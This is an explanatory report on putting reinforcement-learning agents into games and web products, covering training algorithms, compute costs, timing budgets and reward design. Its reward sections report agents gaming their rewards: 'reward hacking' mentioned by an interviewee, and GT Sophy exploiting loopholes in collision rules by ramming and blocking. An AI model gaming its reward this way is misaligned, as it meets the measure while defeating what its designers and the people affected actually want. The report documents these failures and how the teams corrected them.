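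When GT Sophy became a product, the team ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations to meet tight deadlines. Few other studios could do the same, because Sony owned the console maker, the game studio and the research laboratory.

Running extra copies of the software also doesn't shorten an episode. If a task takes five minutes, a team has to wait five minutes for the result of a new policy, whether it runs one copy or a thousand. More copies produce more episodes in that time, but how much those episodes help depends on the learning algorithm.

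### PPO, which learns from fresh steps

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, repeats a cycle of playing and learning:

1. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps. In the settings that *RLtools* (2023) lists for balancing a pendulum, four copies play 1,024 steps each, which gives a batch of 4,096.
2. The algorithm compares a critic network's estimate of future reward with what happened after the agent's action. The difference is called the advantage, written A.
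3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It goes through the batch a few times, twice in the pendulum example.
4. It deletes the batch, and the new policy starts to play.

To keep each change small, PPO uses the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. For each step, it tries to maximize

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an agent turned left with probability 0.30 and the result was better than expected. The formula rewards raising this probability to 0.36, which is 1.2 times the old value, but offers nothing for going further. If the result was worse than expected, the benefit of lowering the probability ends at 0.24. A few lucky or unlucky episodes therefore cannot change the policy drastically in one update.

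PPO has to discard old steps because each advantage depends on what the policy did next. Suppose a football agent early in training runs towards the goal but always misses its shots. In its records, running forward earns no reward. Once the agent has learned to shoot, those records are misleading, because the same run would now often end in a goal. PPO can correct for small changes in the probability of an action, but it does not estimate how the rest of an old episode would go under the new policy.

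### SAC, which reuses old steps

SAC, short for soft actor-critic, also repeats a cycle:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer, including steps from much earlier versions of the policy.
3. Two critics estimate Q(s, a), the future reward after taking action a in situation s. The algorithm adjusts both towards a target value.
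4. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critics rate highly.

The target for a stored step is

y = r + γ · [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where r is the stored reward, s′ is the stored next situation, and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The last term is a bonus for unpredictable actions, which keeps the agent trying alternatives, and α sets its size. If the episode ended at this step, only r remains.

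In the football example, the buffer contains a step from early in training in which the agent ran forward and arrived near the goal. That record stays accurate after the agent learns to shoot, unless the game itself changes. The current policy chooses a better shot from that position and the critics give that shot a higher value, so the agent learns from the old step that running forward is worthwhile.

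SAC's critics, however, learn partly from their own estimates. If they rate a bad action too highly, the policy will favour it, and the error can spread to the targets for earlier situations. Taking the smaller of two estimates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Training can therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same settings, and a team that has to repeat it loses some of the time it saved by using SAC.

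The potential reduction in steps is large. RLtools' settings for the pendulum give PPO 300,000 steps, while a method with SAC's replay buffer and randomness bonus gets 10,000. These settings are for a speed benchmark, so they don't show the fewest steps either method needs, and the ratio may differ in a large game.

### Why Electronic Arts used both

Electronic Arts mostly chose its methods based on how many steps each game could supply. Battlefield 6 ran up to 240 soldiers at once, so Sestini and colleagues could discard steps. They chose PPO because it is simpler, more stable and needs less computation for learning. Training took about two hours. Gillberg and colleagues had also chosen PPO for its stability.

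The football game produced far fewer steps, so Sestini and colleagues used SAC despite its greater complexity. A training session still initially took two to four days.

They wanted a developer to be able to start training at the end of a working day and have a new goalkeeper the next morning. With four-day sessions, a team can try one or two ideas a week, but with overnight training it can try one every working day. A designer at another company told Jacob and colleagues in an interview that each experiment took days, which limited how many designs the team could explore. Fast training also helps when testers find a fault and the agent has to learn again.

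### How the goalkeeper learned overnight

Sestini and colleagues (2025) modified SAC, changing how the goalkeeper practises and how often the algorithm learns from each step. The goalkeeper receives about 110 numbers from the game, describing itself, the ball, the five opponents closest to the goal and four teammates. It outputs a direction and speed of movement.

The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step of play. DQN, the algorithm behind many early Atari results, made one update for every four steps. The goalkeeper's algorithm makes one update per step, and each update includes 512 of the agent's own stored steps. Over a full run, training therefore uses each step about 500 times on average. In the pendulum example, PPO uses each step twice.

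Frequent updates can make a network fit the agent's early, unskilled play so closely that it becomes slow to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. The team therefore resets the policy and critics to new random weights every 100,000 steps but keeps the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. The game then pauses while the new networks go through 6,400 updates on stored steps. The agent's performance drops sharply at each reset and then recovers.

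The team also used the game's existing hand-written goalkeeper. Before each phase of training, they recorded 1,000 episodes of it playing and scored them with the new reward function. At first, half of every training batch came from these recordings, which gave the learning agent examples of useful saves before it could make any itself. The recordings also contained the old goalkeeper's mistakes, so the team removed these episodes after the first reset in each phase.

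The practice scenarios come in three phases:

- The first phase has 11 scenarios, such as catching a slowly rolling ball or facing one unskilled striker.
- The second has 18 and adds situations such as corner kicks and two strikers against the goalkeeper.
- The third has 25, including seven-a-side matches. In one of the hardest, the most skilful computer-controlled strikers face the least skilful defenders.

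The agent moves to the next phase once it succeeds in 90 percent of episodes. Each new phase keeps some earlier scenarios so the agent doesn't forget them.

### What each change contributed

To see which changes mattered, Sestini and colleagues removed them in turn and trained each version five times with different random starting weights.

| Version | Result compared with the full method |
|---|---|
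| No resets and a lower replay ratio | Much worse performance |
| No recordings of the built-in goalkeeper | Slower start, similar final performance |
| Only the final phase of scenarios | Similar performance, but slower to reach its best and less consistent |
| No extra updates during resets | Similar average, sometimes better, but less consistent |
| Standard SAC | Matched the built-in goalkeeper only after four days |

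The resets and the higher replay ratio clearly mattered most, but the team removed them together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. The recordings mainly saved time at the start, which is useful when a team has one night for training, but a team with a week might not need them.

The method works better on some tasks than on others. Sestini and colleagues also tested it on four standard simulated robots, with a limit of 100,000 steps and without a sequence of scenarios. It scored more than three times as much as standard SAC on one robot, did better on average on two others, and scored less than a third as much on a simulated humanoid. They suspect the resets made learning unstable in the humanoid's more complicated body. Another studio would need to test the method on its own game before relying on it.

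The 2025 paper reports 18 to 24 hours of training with four copies of the game. The 2026 paper reports about 12 hours with five copies, which is short enough to run overnight. Neither figure includes the time the team spent designing the scenarios and collecting the recordings.

Waiting for the game probably accounts for only part of those hours. A full run in the 2025 paper lasted 600,000 steps, which would take less than an hour and a half at 120 steps per second. Unless the team counted steps differently in the two figures, most of the time went to other work, such as updating the networks, loading scenarios or testing the agent. A faster game might therefore have saved less time than the low throughput suggests.

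### A separate website for every agent

Training agents to operate websites takes many copies of the site too. If several agents share one online shop, one may delete a product while another is trying to edit it, and the second agent will fail even if it acted correctly. Real sites are even less suitable. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that logins, request limits and changing content prevent a training program from setting up a task or restoring its starting state.

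Common training methods for language-model agents compare several attempts at the same task. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses 8 attempts per task, WEBSERV 12 and CUA-Gym 16. The software's starting state has to be restored for every attempt, in a copy that the other attempts cannot change.

Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, is a common way to make copies of the software for training. It is efficient for a service that starts once and runs for months, but training constantly starts and discards copies. When an agent changes one entry in a database, Docker may copy the whole database file, which can be several gigabytes.

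WEBSERV uses a different system, Incus, with a method called block-level copy-on-write. All copies of a site share the original data, which the system divides into small blocks. If an agent changes a price, WEBSERV stores a new version of the affected block for that agent alone. Lu and colleagues measured the difference for a copy of an online shop.

| Per copy | Docker | WEBSERV |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 8.96 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
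| Storage | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

For 200 copies, storage falls from more than 1,300 GiB to about 5.5 GiB. This also saves time, because writing gigabytes to disk was the main obstacle to starting many copies at once. Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 copies on one machine.

Memory use did not fall, so memory becomes the next limit. The test machine had 1,024 GiB, enough for fewer than 600 copies at 1.74 GiB each. One machine would therefore need smaller websites or much more memory to run the thousands of copies the paper suggests are possible.

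### What a training run costs

Even with efficient copies, web agents gather experience slowly. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), with four more machines running the websites. Each update took about 12 minutes and used 200 attempts, averaging 11 actions each. That is about three actions per second, slower than the commercial game at the start of this section.

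These steps differ from those in a game because a language model may read thousands of words and write out its reasoning before it clicks. It also starts with a lot of knowledge about websites. In this project, the small model had already learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, so reinforcement learning only had to improve an agent that could do many of the tasks. The training raised its average success rate from 54.1 to 57.3 percent.

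Wang and colleagues trained models to use desktop programs and imitation websites. A run with the smaller model used 192 GPUs for about five days, or 23,040 GPU-hours. A run with the larger model used 512 GPUs for about the same time, or 61,440 GPU-hours. At the rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour used in *Athanor* (2026), a study of automated AI research, the two runs would cost about $80,000 and $214,000. These estimates leave out staff, any failed experiments and the computers that ran the desktop programs.

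Most of this cost came from attempting tasks rather than updating the model. The run consisted of 1,000 updates, each based on 128 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about two million attempts in total. In a similar desktop environment, *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports an average of five minutes per attempt, including resetting the computer and waiting for the model. At that rate, two million attempts would take one virtual computer more than 19 years, but Wang and colleagues used 2,000 at once.

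A few slow attempts can also delay an entire update. In Athanor's training runs, GPUs sat almost idle for 155 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the total, waiting for the longest attempt in each batch. Wang and colleagues reduced such delays by starting 20 attempts at each task and keeping the first 16 valid ones. This may favour short attempts, which could be a problem for tasks that take a long time. Training also made attempts 33 to 45 percent shorter at the same level of performance, because the agent learned to give several commands at once, such as typing a word and pressing Enter.

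The largest companies can run far more attempts in parallel. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough for tens of thousands of desktop environments at once. Small projects can still be cheap. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) reports a cost of $76 for one reinforcement-learning run on a small set of web tasks (38 GPU-hours at $2 each), excluding discarded runs.

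Training on a moderate budget can still take more than a day. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports 36 hours for 80 updates on desktop tasks (about 27 minutes each) and 32 hours for 100 updates in a browser (about 19 minutes each). At that speed, a team that needs to retrain after every change to a website would soon fall behind.

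## Running the trained agent within the product's time budget

Training can take all night on powerful computers, but the finished agent has to make its decisions while the customer is using the product. A game that runs at 60 frames per second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. In that time it has to read the controller, move every object, check for collisions, update animations and sound, control all the characters and prepare the picture. If it finishes late, the old picture stays on the screen and the player sees a stutter.

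The characters get a small share of this time, and the studio has to plan for the slowest machine it supports. The shooter VALORANT runs at 30 frames per second or more on the slowest supported computers, according to Epic Games, which makes the Unreal Engine software the game is built on. Computers with modern graphics cards often draw a whole frame in one to three milliseconds. Testing a neural network on a fast machine therefore tells a developer little about whether it will run within the time limit on a slow one.

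Online games also run on servers, where the company pays for every processor core. Brent Randall's *VALORANT's 128-Tick Servers* (2020) explains how Riot Games set a time budget for one such game. The server updates the game 128 times per second, which leaves 7.8 milliseconds per update. To keep costs down, Riot wanted each core to run three matches, so each match got 2.6 milliseconds. Reserving 10 percent for the operating system and other programs left 2.34 milliseconds for everything in the match. Early versions took 50 milliseconds. The developers sorted the code into categories such as movement, animation and networking, and gave each its own time budget.

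The same program can also slow down when other programs are running on the same machine. In one of Riot's load tests, an update took 1.5 milliseconds with a single match on the machine and 5.7 milliseconds with 168, mainly because the processor cores shared a fast memory too small for all of them. A neural network that runs within its time limit on an idle server could therefore exceed it when the server is full.

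### 200 microseconds for a goalkeeper

The goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25 has 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) per decision, or 1.2 percent of a frame at 60 frames per second. This must cover reading the observations from the game, running the network and returning the action. The limit is strict because the goalkeeper's behaviour comes from several connected systems, each with its own allowance of processor time. Sestini and colleagues measured 170 microseconds on the weakest configuration they tested.

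Their network has five layers of 256 units. With about 110 inputs, the first layer needs 110 × 256 = 28,160 weights, and each of the other four needs 256 × 256 = 65,536. The total is about 290,000, close to the 300,000 parameters they report. Doubling the width to 512 units would nearly quadruple the number of weights, and the team would almost certainly exceed the time limit because they have only 30 microseconds to spare.

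The goalkeeper takes 170 microseconds to choose an action, which it does once every five frames. This averages 34 microseconds per frame, but the full 170 microseconds fall within a single frame, which still has to finish on time.

The test agents in Battlefield 2042 had even less time. The existing scripted system needed under 100 microseconds per decision, and Gillberg and colleagues treated this as the upper limit for a learned replacement. Their models had between a thousand and a million parameters. The helicopter network had two layers, of 512 and 256 units, which works out to roughly 180,000 weights. The researchers recommend using the smallest network that doesn't make the agent worse. They also advise including as much useful information in the observations as the game can collect without slowing down, but warn that rays and images can take too much computation to collect, which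 is also why the soldiers in Battlefield 6 use a map.

### Why the usual speed-ups help less

Neural networks usually run fastest when they process inputs in batches. During training, a server can calculate the actions of 250 helicopters together, so it fetches each weight from memory once and uses it 250 times. In the finished game, other code typically requests one character's action and waits for the result. Gillberg and colleagues often had to run the network for a single agent at a time, which loses most of the benefit of batching.

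Neural networks usually run on a graphics processor, but in a game that processor is also rendering the game. Even when it has spare capacity, sending it a hundred numbers and waiting for the result can take longer than calculating the answer on the main processor. A team has to find out for each platform whether its model can use the graphics processor.

Customers' machines also lack the training software. Gillberg and colleagues exported their trained policies to ONNX, a standard file format that describes a network's layers and weights, and packaged the file with the rest of the game's data. When an agent climbs into a helicopter, the game loads the file and a small program called a runtime carries out the calculations. The game collects observations with the same code used in training, which removes one possible difference between training and deployment. They expect a large game with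 many learned characters to need a faster runtime written specifically for it.

Sony AI's engineers used Sony's own neural-network software to run GT Sophy's policy on the PlayStation 5, then optimized it further for speed. They also built a pipeline for delivering new models to the game, so they would not have to repeat all this work for each model.

Storing the weights less precisely can save time and memory. Training normally uses 32 bits per weight, so the goalkeeper's 300,000 parameters would take up 1.2 megabytes. With 8 bits they would take up 0.3 megabytes. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding can change each by up to 0.004. Most decisions would hardly change, but the helicopter fires when an output reaches 0.5, and a small error could push 0.499 over that threshold. A team should therefore retest the rounded policy. Gillberg and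 colleagues recommend the method but did not use it in their experiments.

Sestini and colleagues suggest pairing a small policy with a much larger critic. The critic runs only during training, so its size doesn't slow the game for the player. A larger critic does slow each training update, which matters if training has to finish overnight. They propose this as a direction for research and don't report trying it.

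### Ten Counter-Strike players on one processor core

Counter-Strike: Global Offensive is a shooter in which two teams of up to five fight over a bomb. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that decides where every character on both teams moves. According to the paper, such games usually allow only a few milliseconds on one processor core for controlling characters. An earlier bot, which learned to play from the picture on the screen, needed 800 times that much computing power.

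Their starting point was a network for self-driving cars that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. It compares every item in its input with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of items. Durst and colleagues made several cuts:

- The network plays on one map, so its input needs no description of the walls. Another map would need its own training data and its own network.
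- It looks only a quarter of a second ahead, while the driving network predicts five seconds. With ten players and three moments in time, there are 30 items and 900 comparisons per layer. Five seconds at the same spacing would mean 410 items and about 168,000 comparisons.
- It receives only the current situation. Adding earlier ones made the bots repeat their previous movements, so this cut improved the result as well.
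- Hand-written rules do the aiming and shooting.

The finished network has 5.4 million parameters, 18 times as many as the goalkeeper's. It takes 8 milliseconds to compute commands for all ten players. The game reuses these commands for 16 updates, or 125 milliseconds, which is about how often a person can change direction on a keyboard. The computation therefore averages 0.5 milliseconds per update, or 50 microseconds per player.

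Durst and colleagues conclude that a commercial server could plausibly run the agent, which needs an average of 0.5 milliseconds per update. However, at 128 updates per second, each update lasts 7.8 milliseconds, and a single calculation takes longer than that. The server could run the calculation in the background and use the result an update or two later, which players would be unlikely to notice. Randall considers average computing time the most important measure for a company that runs many matches at once, and Riot similarly lowered its average by calculating animations only every fourth update. Even so, the agent would take up a fifth of the 2.34 milliseconds that VALORANT allows for all of a match's processing in each update.

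To test whether the movement looked human, the researchers showed recordings of eight situations to fifteen people whose Counter-Strike experience ranged from none to expert. Each situation had four versions, played by professionals, the new bots, bots that followed the researchers' hand-written rules, and the game's built-in bots. The viewers ranked the versions without knowing which was which. The professionals came first. The new bots were rated 16 percent higher than the rule-following bots and 59 percent higher than the built-in ones.

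The viewers saw the matches from above and could see through walls, a view that helps in judging teamwork but that players don't have. When experts played with and against the bots, they were too absorbed in the game to judge how the others moved, so the result was inconclusive. Larger versions of the network matched the positions of human players somewhat better but took longer to run, so the time limit made the bots somewhat less realistic.

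This network learned by imitating 123 hours of professional play, without reinforcement learning. A network trained with reinforcement learning would have had the same time limit, because the length of a frame doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

### Seconds per action on the web

A web agent makes far fewer decisions, but nearly every one requires a call to a large model. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a 2026 survey, separates the time for one step, in which the agent observes, plans, acts and checks the result, from the time for the whole task. *WebPageBench* (2026) reports a run of 152 web tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 7.8 steps and 221 seconds per task. That is about 28 seconds per step, more than 160,000 times as long as one of the goalkeeper's decisions.

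The model usually accounts for most of an agent's running time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 desktop tasks. Planning and checking took most of the time, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took about 1 percent for one agent and 3 percent for the other. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took 12 minutes, compared with less than 30 seconds for a person with basic computer skills. Observations could also be slow, with the accessibility tree taking between 3 and 26 seconds to produce.

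Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones, because each call included the history of all the previous steps. If every step adds the same amount of text, an agent sends 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 portions over ten steps and 210 over twenty. An agent that gets lost therefore quickly becomes expensive. One of the agents spent 27 minutes and $8.47 on 18 steps of clicking in the wrong place while trying to change a browser's search engine.

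Those agents used models from early 2025. Newer ones are faster, but they still take much longer than people on short tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 small tasks, such as moving a slider or filtering a table. On the tasks they completed, the agents averaged between 14 and 72 seconds, depending on the model and interface, while a person needed about four seconds.

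Longer tasks vary more in time and price. *Skim* (2026) measured three agents on 151 tasks, most of which involved looking up information. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) covers 180 longer tasks on live websites. Browser Use sells one of the models it compares, so its scores need some caution.

| Test | Model or agent | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skim* | Three web agents | 30–120 seconds | $0.20–0.50 |
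| *WebPageBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 minutes | $0.12 |
| Browser Use | Its own fast model (score 72.9) | 9.2 minutes | $0.11 |
| Browser Use | GPT-6.1 Sol (81.3) | 14.3 minutes | $1.92 |
| Browser Use | GPT-6 Astra (77.9) | 8.7 minutes | $10.77 |

The tasks differ, so only the Browser Use rows are directly comparable. In those rows, the most expensive model scored lower than one that cost less than a fifth as much. The software around the model also affects the cost. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the same 300 tasks cost $166 ($0.55 per task) with GPT-6.1 Sol in one agent program and about $800 ($2.67 per task) with Claude Opus 4.7 in another.

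Failed attempts also cost money. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests everyday tasks on live websites, GLM-5 completed 24.2 percent of tasks at $0.64 per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3 percent at 12 times the price. Each completed task therefore cost about $2.60 with GLM-5 and $23 with Claude. Using Claude instead of GLM-5 cost about $77 more for each additional task completed.

### When a slow agent is acceptable

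If a web task takes an office worker ten minutes at $30 per hour, the worker's time costs $5. An agent that takes 14 minutes and costs $1.92 is then worth using if the worker can do something else meanwhile and check the result quickly. If the worker has to watch every click, the agent saves nothing. Using the agent to move a slider also makes little sense, because a person can do that in four seconds, which is about three cents' worth of time.

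Slow agents therefore suit work that can run in the background, like comparing prices or testing a game overnight. When someone is waiting, it may be worth giving up a little accuracy for speed. *WARC-Bench* (2025) argues that users often prefer a faster agent to a slightly more accurate one, though this will depend on how serious a mistake would be for them.

Developers can also shorten the wait. Clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter need only one look at the screen, so one call to the model can cover all three. Abhyankar and colleagues found that grouping actions this way reduces the average number of steps a spreadsheet task requires from 13.2 to 4.5. Smaller models help with simple work. *WebChallenger* (2026) estimates a cost of about $0.03 per task for models that run on a single desktop computer. Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, a web agent with seven billion parameters, needs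 about 16 steps per task, compared with 41 for another agent built on the same base model.

Extra reasoning improves results more on some tasks than on others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared reasoning-effort settings of GPT-6 Astra on two sets of desktop tasks. On OSWorld, medium effort scored within two points of the highest setting and took 29 percent less time. On its successor, OSWorld2, going from medium to high effort raised the score by 7.8 points and took only 10 percent more time.

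None of these savings brings a large model close to a game's limits. At the *WebPageBench* price of about 1.5 cents per step, a large model making a goalkeeper's 12 decisions per second would cost around $11 per minute. The goalkeeper's small network runs on the player's console, so the studio pays nothing extra however long the match lasts.

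## When the training score is not what the product needs

A research environment comes with a score, such as the points in an Atari game. The makers of a product usually want something no program measures, like an enjoyable opponent or code that colleagues will accept. They have to choose a measurable substitute, and training improves the substitute whether or not the product gets better. Pensieve's reward, for example, used bits per second as a stand-in for picture quality.

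A designer told Jacob and colleagues that training graphs were useful only when the reward exactly matched the desired outcome. Suspiciously high scores came from "reward hacking", in which the agent earned rewards without completing the task. An engineer in the same study said that better numbers did not necessarily mean a better experience for the player, so the team also regularly watched recordings of the agent.

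### GT Sophy's bad manners

GT Sophy first raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on 2 July 2021. Just over a week earlier, its developers tested the latest agents against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital. The agents rammed cars out of their way and blocked drivers who tried to pass, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). The feedback was that the agents would be thrown out of the real event.

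In top-level racing, the game does not enforce all the rules. Judges called stewards watch the race and hand out penalties, according to Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* (2022). The GT Sophy agent trained without stewards, so its reward had to take their place. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward that adds together eight hand-weighted parts.

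| Part of the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, counted only while the car is on it |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the track, multiplied by speed or speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a direction they are not pointing (not used on the Sarthe track) |
| Passing bonus | Ground gained on nearby cars, with an equal penalty for ground lost |
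| Any-collision penalty | Contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | The squared difference in speed when the agent hits a car from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Contact that is probably the agent's fault (used only on the Sarthe track) |

Some of these parts make up for weaknesses in others. An agent rewarded for progress but not for passing learned to stay behind a fast car, because following it earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The passing bonus gave the agent a reason to overtake.

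Collisions were harder to handle. At first the team penalized the agent for every collision, including those that other drivers caused. The agent became timid and braked when cars came near, which opponents could have learned to exploit. To show the effect clearly, the researchers trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

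The obvious improvement was to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. But the game reports only that two cars have touched, and stewards decide who is to blame from the context, including what happens to the cars afterwards. Sony's researchers considered training a classifier to sort collisions by who was at fault, but they had too few labelled examples. So they wrote rules based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. The agent found loopholes in every version. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, told Sony AI that the more precisely they tried to define a collision, the more aggressive the agent became.

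Suppose an agent earns 5 points for passing a car and loses 10 for hitting one from behind. If it can't pass cleanly, it can push the other car aside with its door and keep all 5 points, because the rule doesn't cover that kind of contact. A rule about doors would still allow pushing from other angles. With a 6-point penalty for any contact, the agent would lose more points than it earns by pushing past a car, but it would also lose 6 points whenever another car hit it, so it would have a reason to stay away from other cars.

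In the last week before the race, the team compromised by setting a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, and an additional, larger one for clear misconduct. On the Sarthe track, misconduct included sideswiping a car on a straight and hitting one in the middle of a turn.

### Why the same penalty worked later

The penalty for any contact made the early agents timid, but not the final version. Sony AI says this is because the final agent was better at driving close to other cars, so it could race hard without touching them, and because it had trained against a better selection of opponents.

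The researchers tested how practice opponents affect an agent by training five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then racing them against the October 2021 version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because those drivers behaved too much alike. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept their distance and raced poorly. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both speed and manners. A team that adjusts only the reward may therefore be trying to fix a problem caused by the practice opponents.

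In the July event, GT Sophy's four cars received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one penalty. The human team won 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52, but in the final race it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The reward had produced an agent whose driving was acceptable to stewards but no cleaner than its opponents'.

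Wurman and colleagues also trained agents without some of the collision penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged all of these agents much too unsportsmanlike. The researchers could count "questionable collisions" automatically, but the count was only a rough guide to what a steward would penalize.

### Slowing the agent down for ordinary players

An agent that beats champions is a poor opponent for most people who buy the game. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* describes the agent's first release in Gran Turismo 7, in February 2023, which had beginner, intermediate and expert levels. The Drive's *Gran Turismo Looks to Bring Superhuman AI Racer to More Cars* reports that Sony made the agent beatable only by giving it slower cars.

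Players liked the agent, but many asked for a way to lower its skill. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told GTPlanet in *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023) that making an agent slower "in a real human way" was much harder than players assumed. A car can lose two seconds a lap by braking a little early at every bend, or by driving perfectly except for one stop. A reward based only on lap time is the same for both.

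In one experiment, the researchers encouraged GT Sophy to explore different ways of controlling how its tyres slide. Kaushik Subramanian told Sony AI that, in an extreme version, the agent slowed down by drifting and spinning through full circles while still moving along the track. The team liked the trick enough to train it deliberately for an exhibition, but it doesn't resemble an average driver's lap.

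The researchers also tried ignoring the agent's control inputs at random moments, so it had to recover as a person does after a slip. GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023) reports that the permanent version, released that November, sometimes loses control in a turn or steers too late and leaves the track. This version is deliberately not superhuman. Experts at Polyphony Digital tried each new version and pointed out behaviour they found unacceptable. The researchers then identified which part of the reward had probably caused it, changed or removed that part, and retrained the agent. Subramanian said getting the level of aggression right was still a challenge.

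For a later exhibition, Sony built a version with five pace settings. Patrick MacAlpine, another of the researchers, told GTPlanet that each setting determined how much the agent tried to spare its tyres. Saving fuel also slowed it down. This seems better than adding random errors, because human drivers slow down for the same reasons. It also lets a player choose the pace without a separate agent for each level. However, the evidence that players enjoy racing GT Sophy comes mainly from Sony's account of their comments, and Sony has not published a comparison of how much they enjoy each method of slowing it down.

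### A goalkeeper that never gets tired

While Sestini and colleagues were designing the reward for EA's goalkeeper with a professional's advice, they looked first at the agent's style and paid less attention to how many shots it saved. The resulting reward has three components:

- a reward for catching or deflecting the ball
- a smaller, continuous reward for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, which covers as much of the goal as possible
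- penalties for jerky or unnecessary movement

The penalties are there because a human goalkeeper has to save energy, while the agent never tires. Suppose constant small adjustments raise the chance of a save from 50 to 52 percent, and a save is worth 10 points. Without a penalty, the adjustments earn 0.2 points on average, so the agent never stands still. With a penalty of 0.005 points per adjustment, a hundred adjustments lose 0.5 points, which is more than they earn. The agent then scores higher by moving only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

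Early agents beat the game's hand-written goalkeeper, but they moved so restlessly that they were neither believable nor fun to play against. With the professional's help, the team concluded that smooth movement mattered more than performance. They report that the finished agent still moves less smoothly than the hand-written goalkeeper.

In an automatic test of 2,000 shots, the agent saved 73.5 percent and the hand-written goalkeeper 65.6 percent. An experienced player then faced both in about 400 short seven-a-side games, without knowing which was in goal. The agent saved 54.1 percent of shots and the hand-written goalkeeper 48.3 percent. With so few games, this gap could be due to chance, so the automatic test is better evidence that the agent saves more shots.

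The player found the agent's movement much more realistic and said that scoring against it felt rewarding. One-on-one attacks and passes across the goal no longer guaranteed a goal. The professional goalkeeper praised how the agent gained ground as a striker entered the penalty area, saying "the goalkeeper plays it really well!" These encouraging comments come from only one tester and the expert who helped design the reward. Sestini and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that playtesters also found the new goalkeeper more believable, but they do not give the number of testers or their ratings.

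### Believable opponents and designers' control

Studios generally do not want an agent that nobody can beat. Sestini and colleagues argue that a superhuman opponent can frustrate players. A goalkeeper should behave like a professional and a soldier should use credible tactics, but both aims are hard to express as a formula.

The reward for the soldiers in Battlefield 6 only encourages them to approach their destination and penalizes them for hitting obstacles, and the team did not try to reward natural movement. Sestini and colleagues nevertheless consider the soldiers' movement more natural than that of soldiers controlled by hand-written code, mainly because the network can steer in any direction, while the old system follows rigid paths through a simplified map. They base this on example routes, not on a test with players. This case suggests that a team should find out why a character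 looks artificial before designing an elaborate reward, because the cause may not be the reward.

The people Jacob and colleagues interviewed described several qualities that a win rate doesn't measure. Two engineers found it harder to design a good opponent for novices than for experienced players. Another said that an easy enemy should make poor choices that are still interesting. Enemies in a shooting game also have to be readable, meaning that players can tell what they are about to do. These enemies are meant to be defeated, and players have no fair chance to avoid an attack they can't see coming. Training an agent only to win rewards it for making such attacks.

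Seven of the seventeen participants stressed the importance of designers' control. One designer who used reinforcement learning felt that it added a layer between the designer and the game. To change a character, the designer had to set a goal, train an agent, watch the result, adjust the settings and try again. This worked badly for open-ended games, where the designer wanted to explore many experiences but had to define a specific task for each one.

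Hand-written characters do not always give designers control either. At one studio, designers could rearrange blocks of behaviour but had to ask an engineer to change what was inside them. Sestini and colleagues think reinforcement learning has an advantage here because experts who cannot program can help define a reward. The goalkeeper project partly supports this, but the team needed extensive experiments to turn the professional's advice into a reward formula.

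### How to measure whether an agent seems human

Developers usually check whether an agent seems human with a version of the Turing test, in which judges watch or play against a character and guess whether a person controls it. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trace the test's use in video games to a 2008 competition based on the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. They also cite a study of the fighting game Street Fighter IV in which a learning agent scored 0.64 for human-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the best human and about 0.3 for ordinary bots.

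The result of such a test depends heavily on how the researchers set it up. People play in very different ways, and a beginner can look as strange as a bot to a judge who expects an expert. Judges also rate the same bot differently depending on whether they watch it in first person or from behind. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, offer too little to judge because even random choices are a reasonable strategy.

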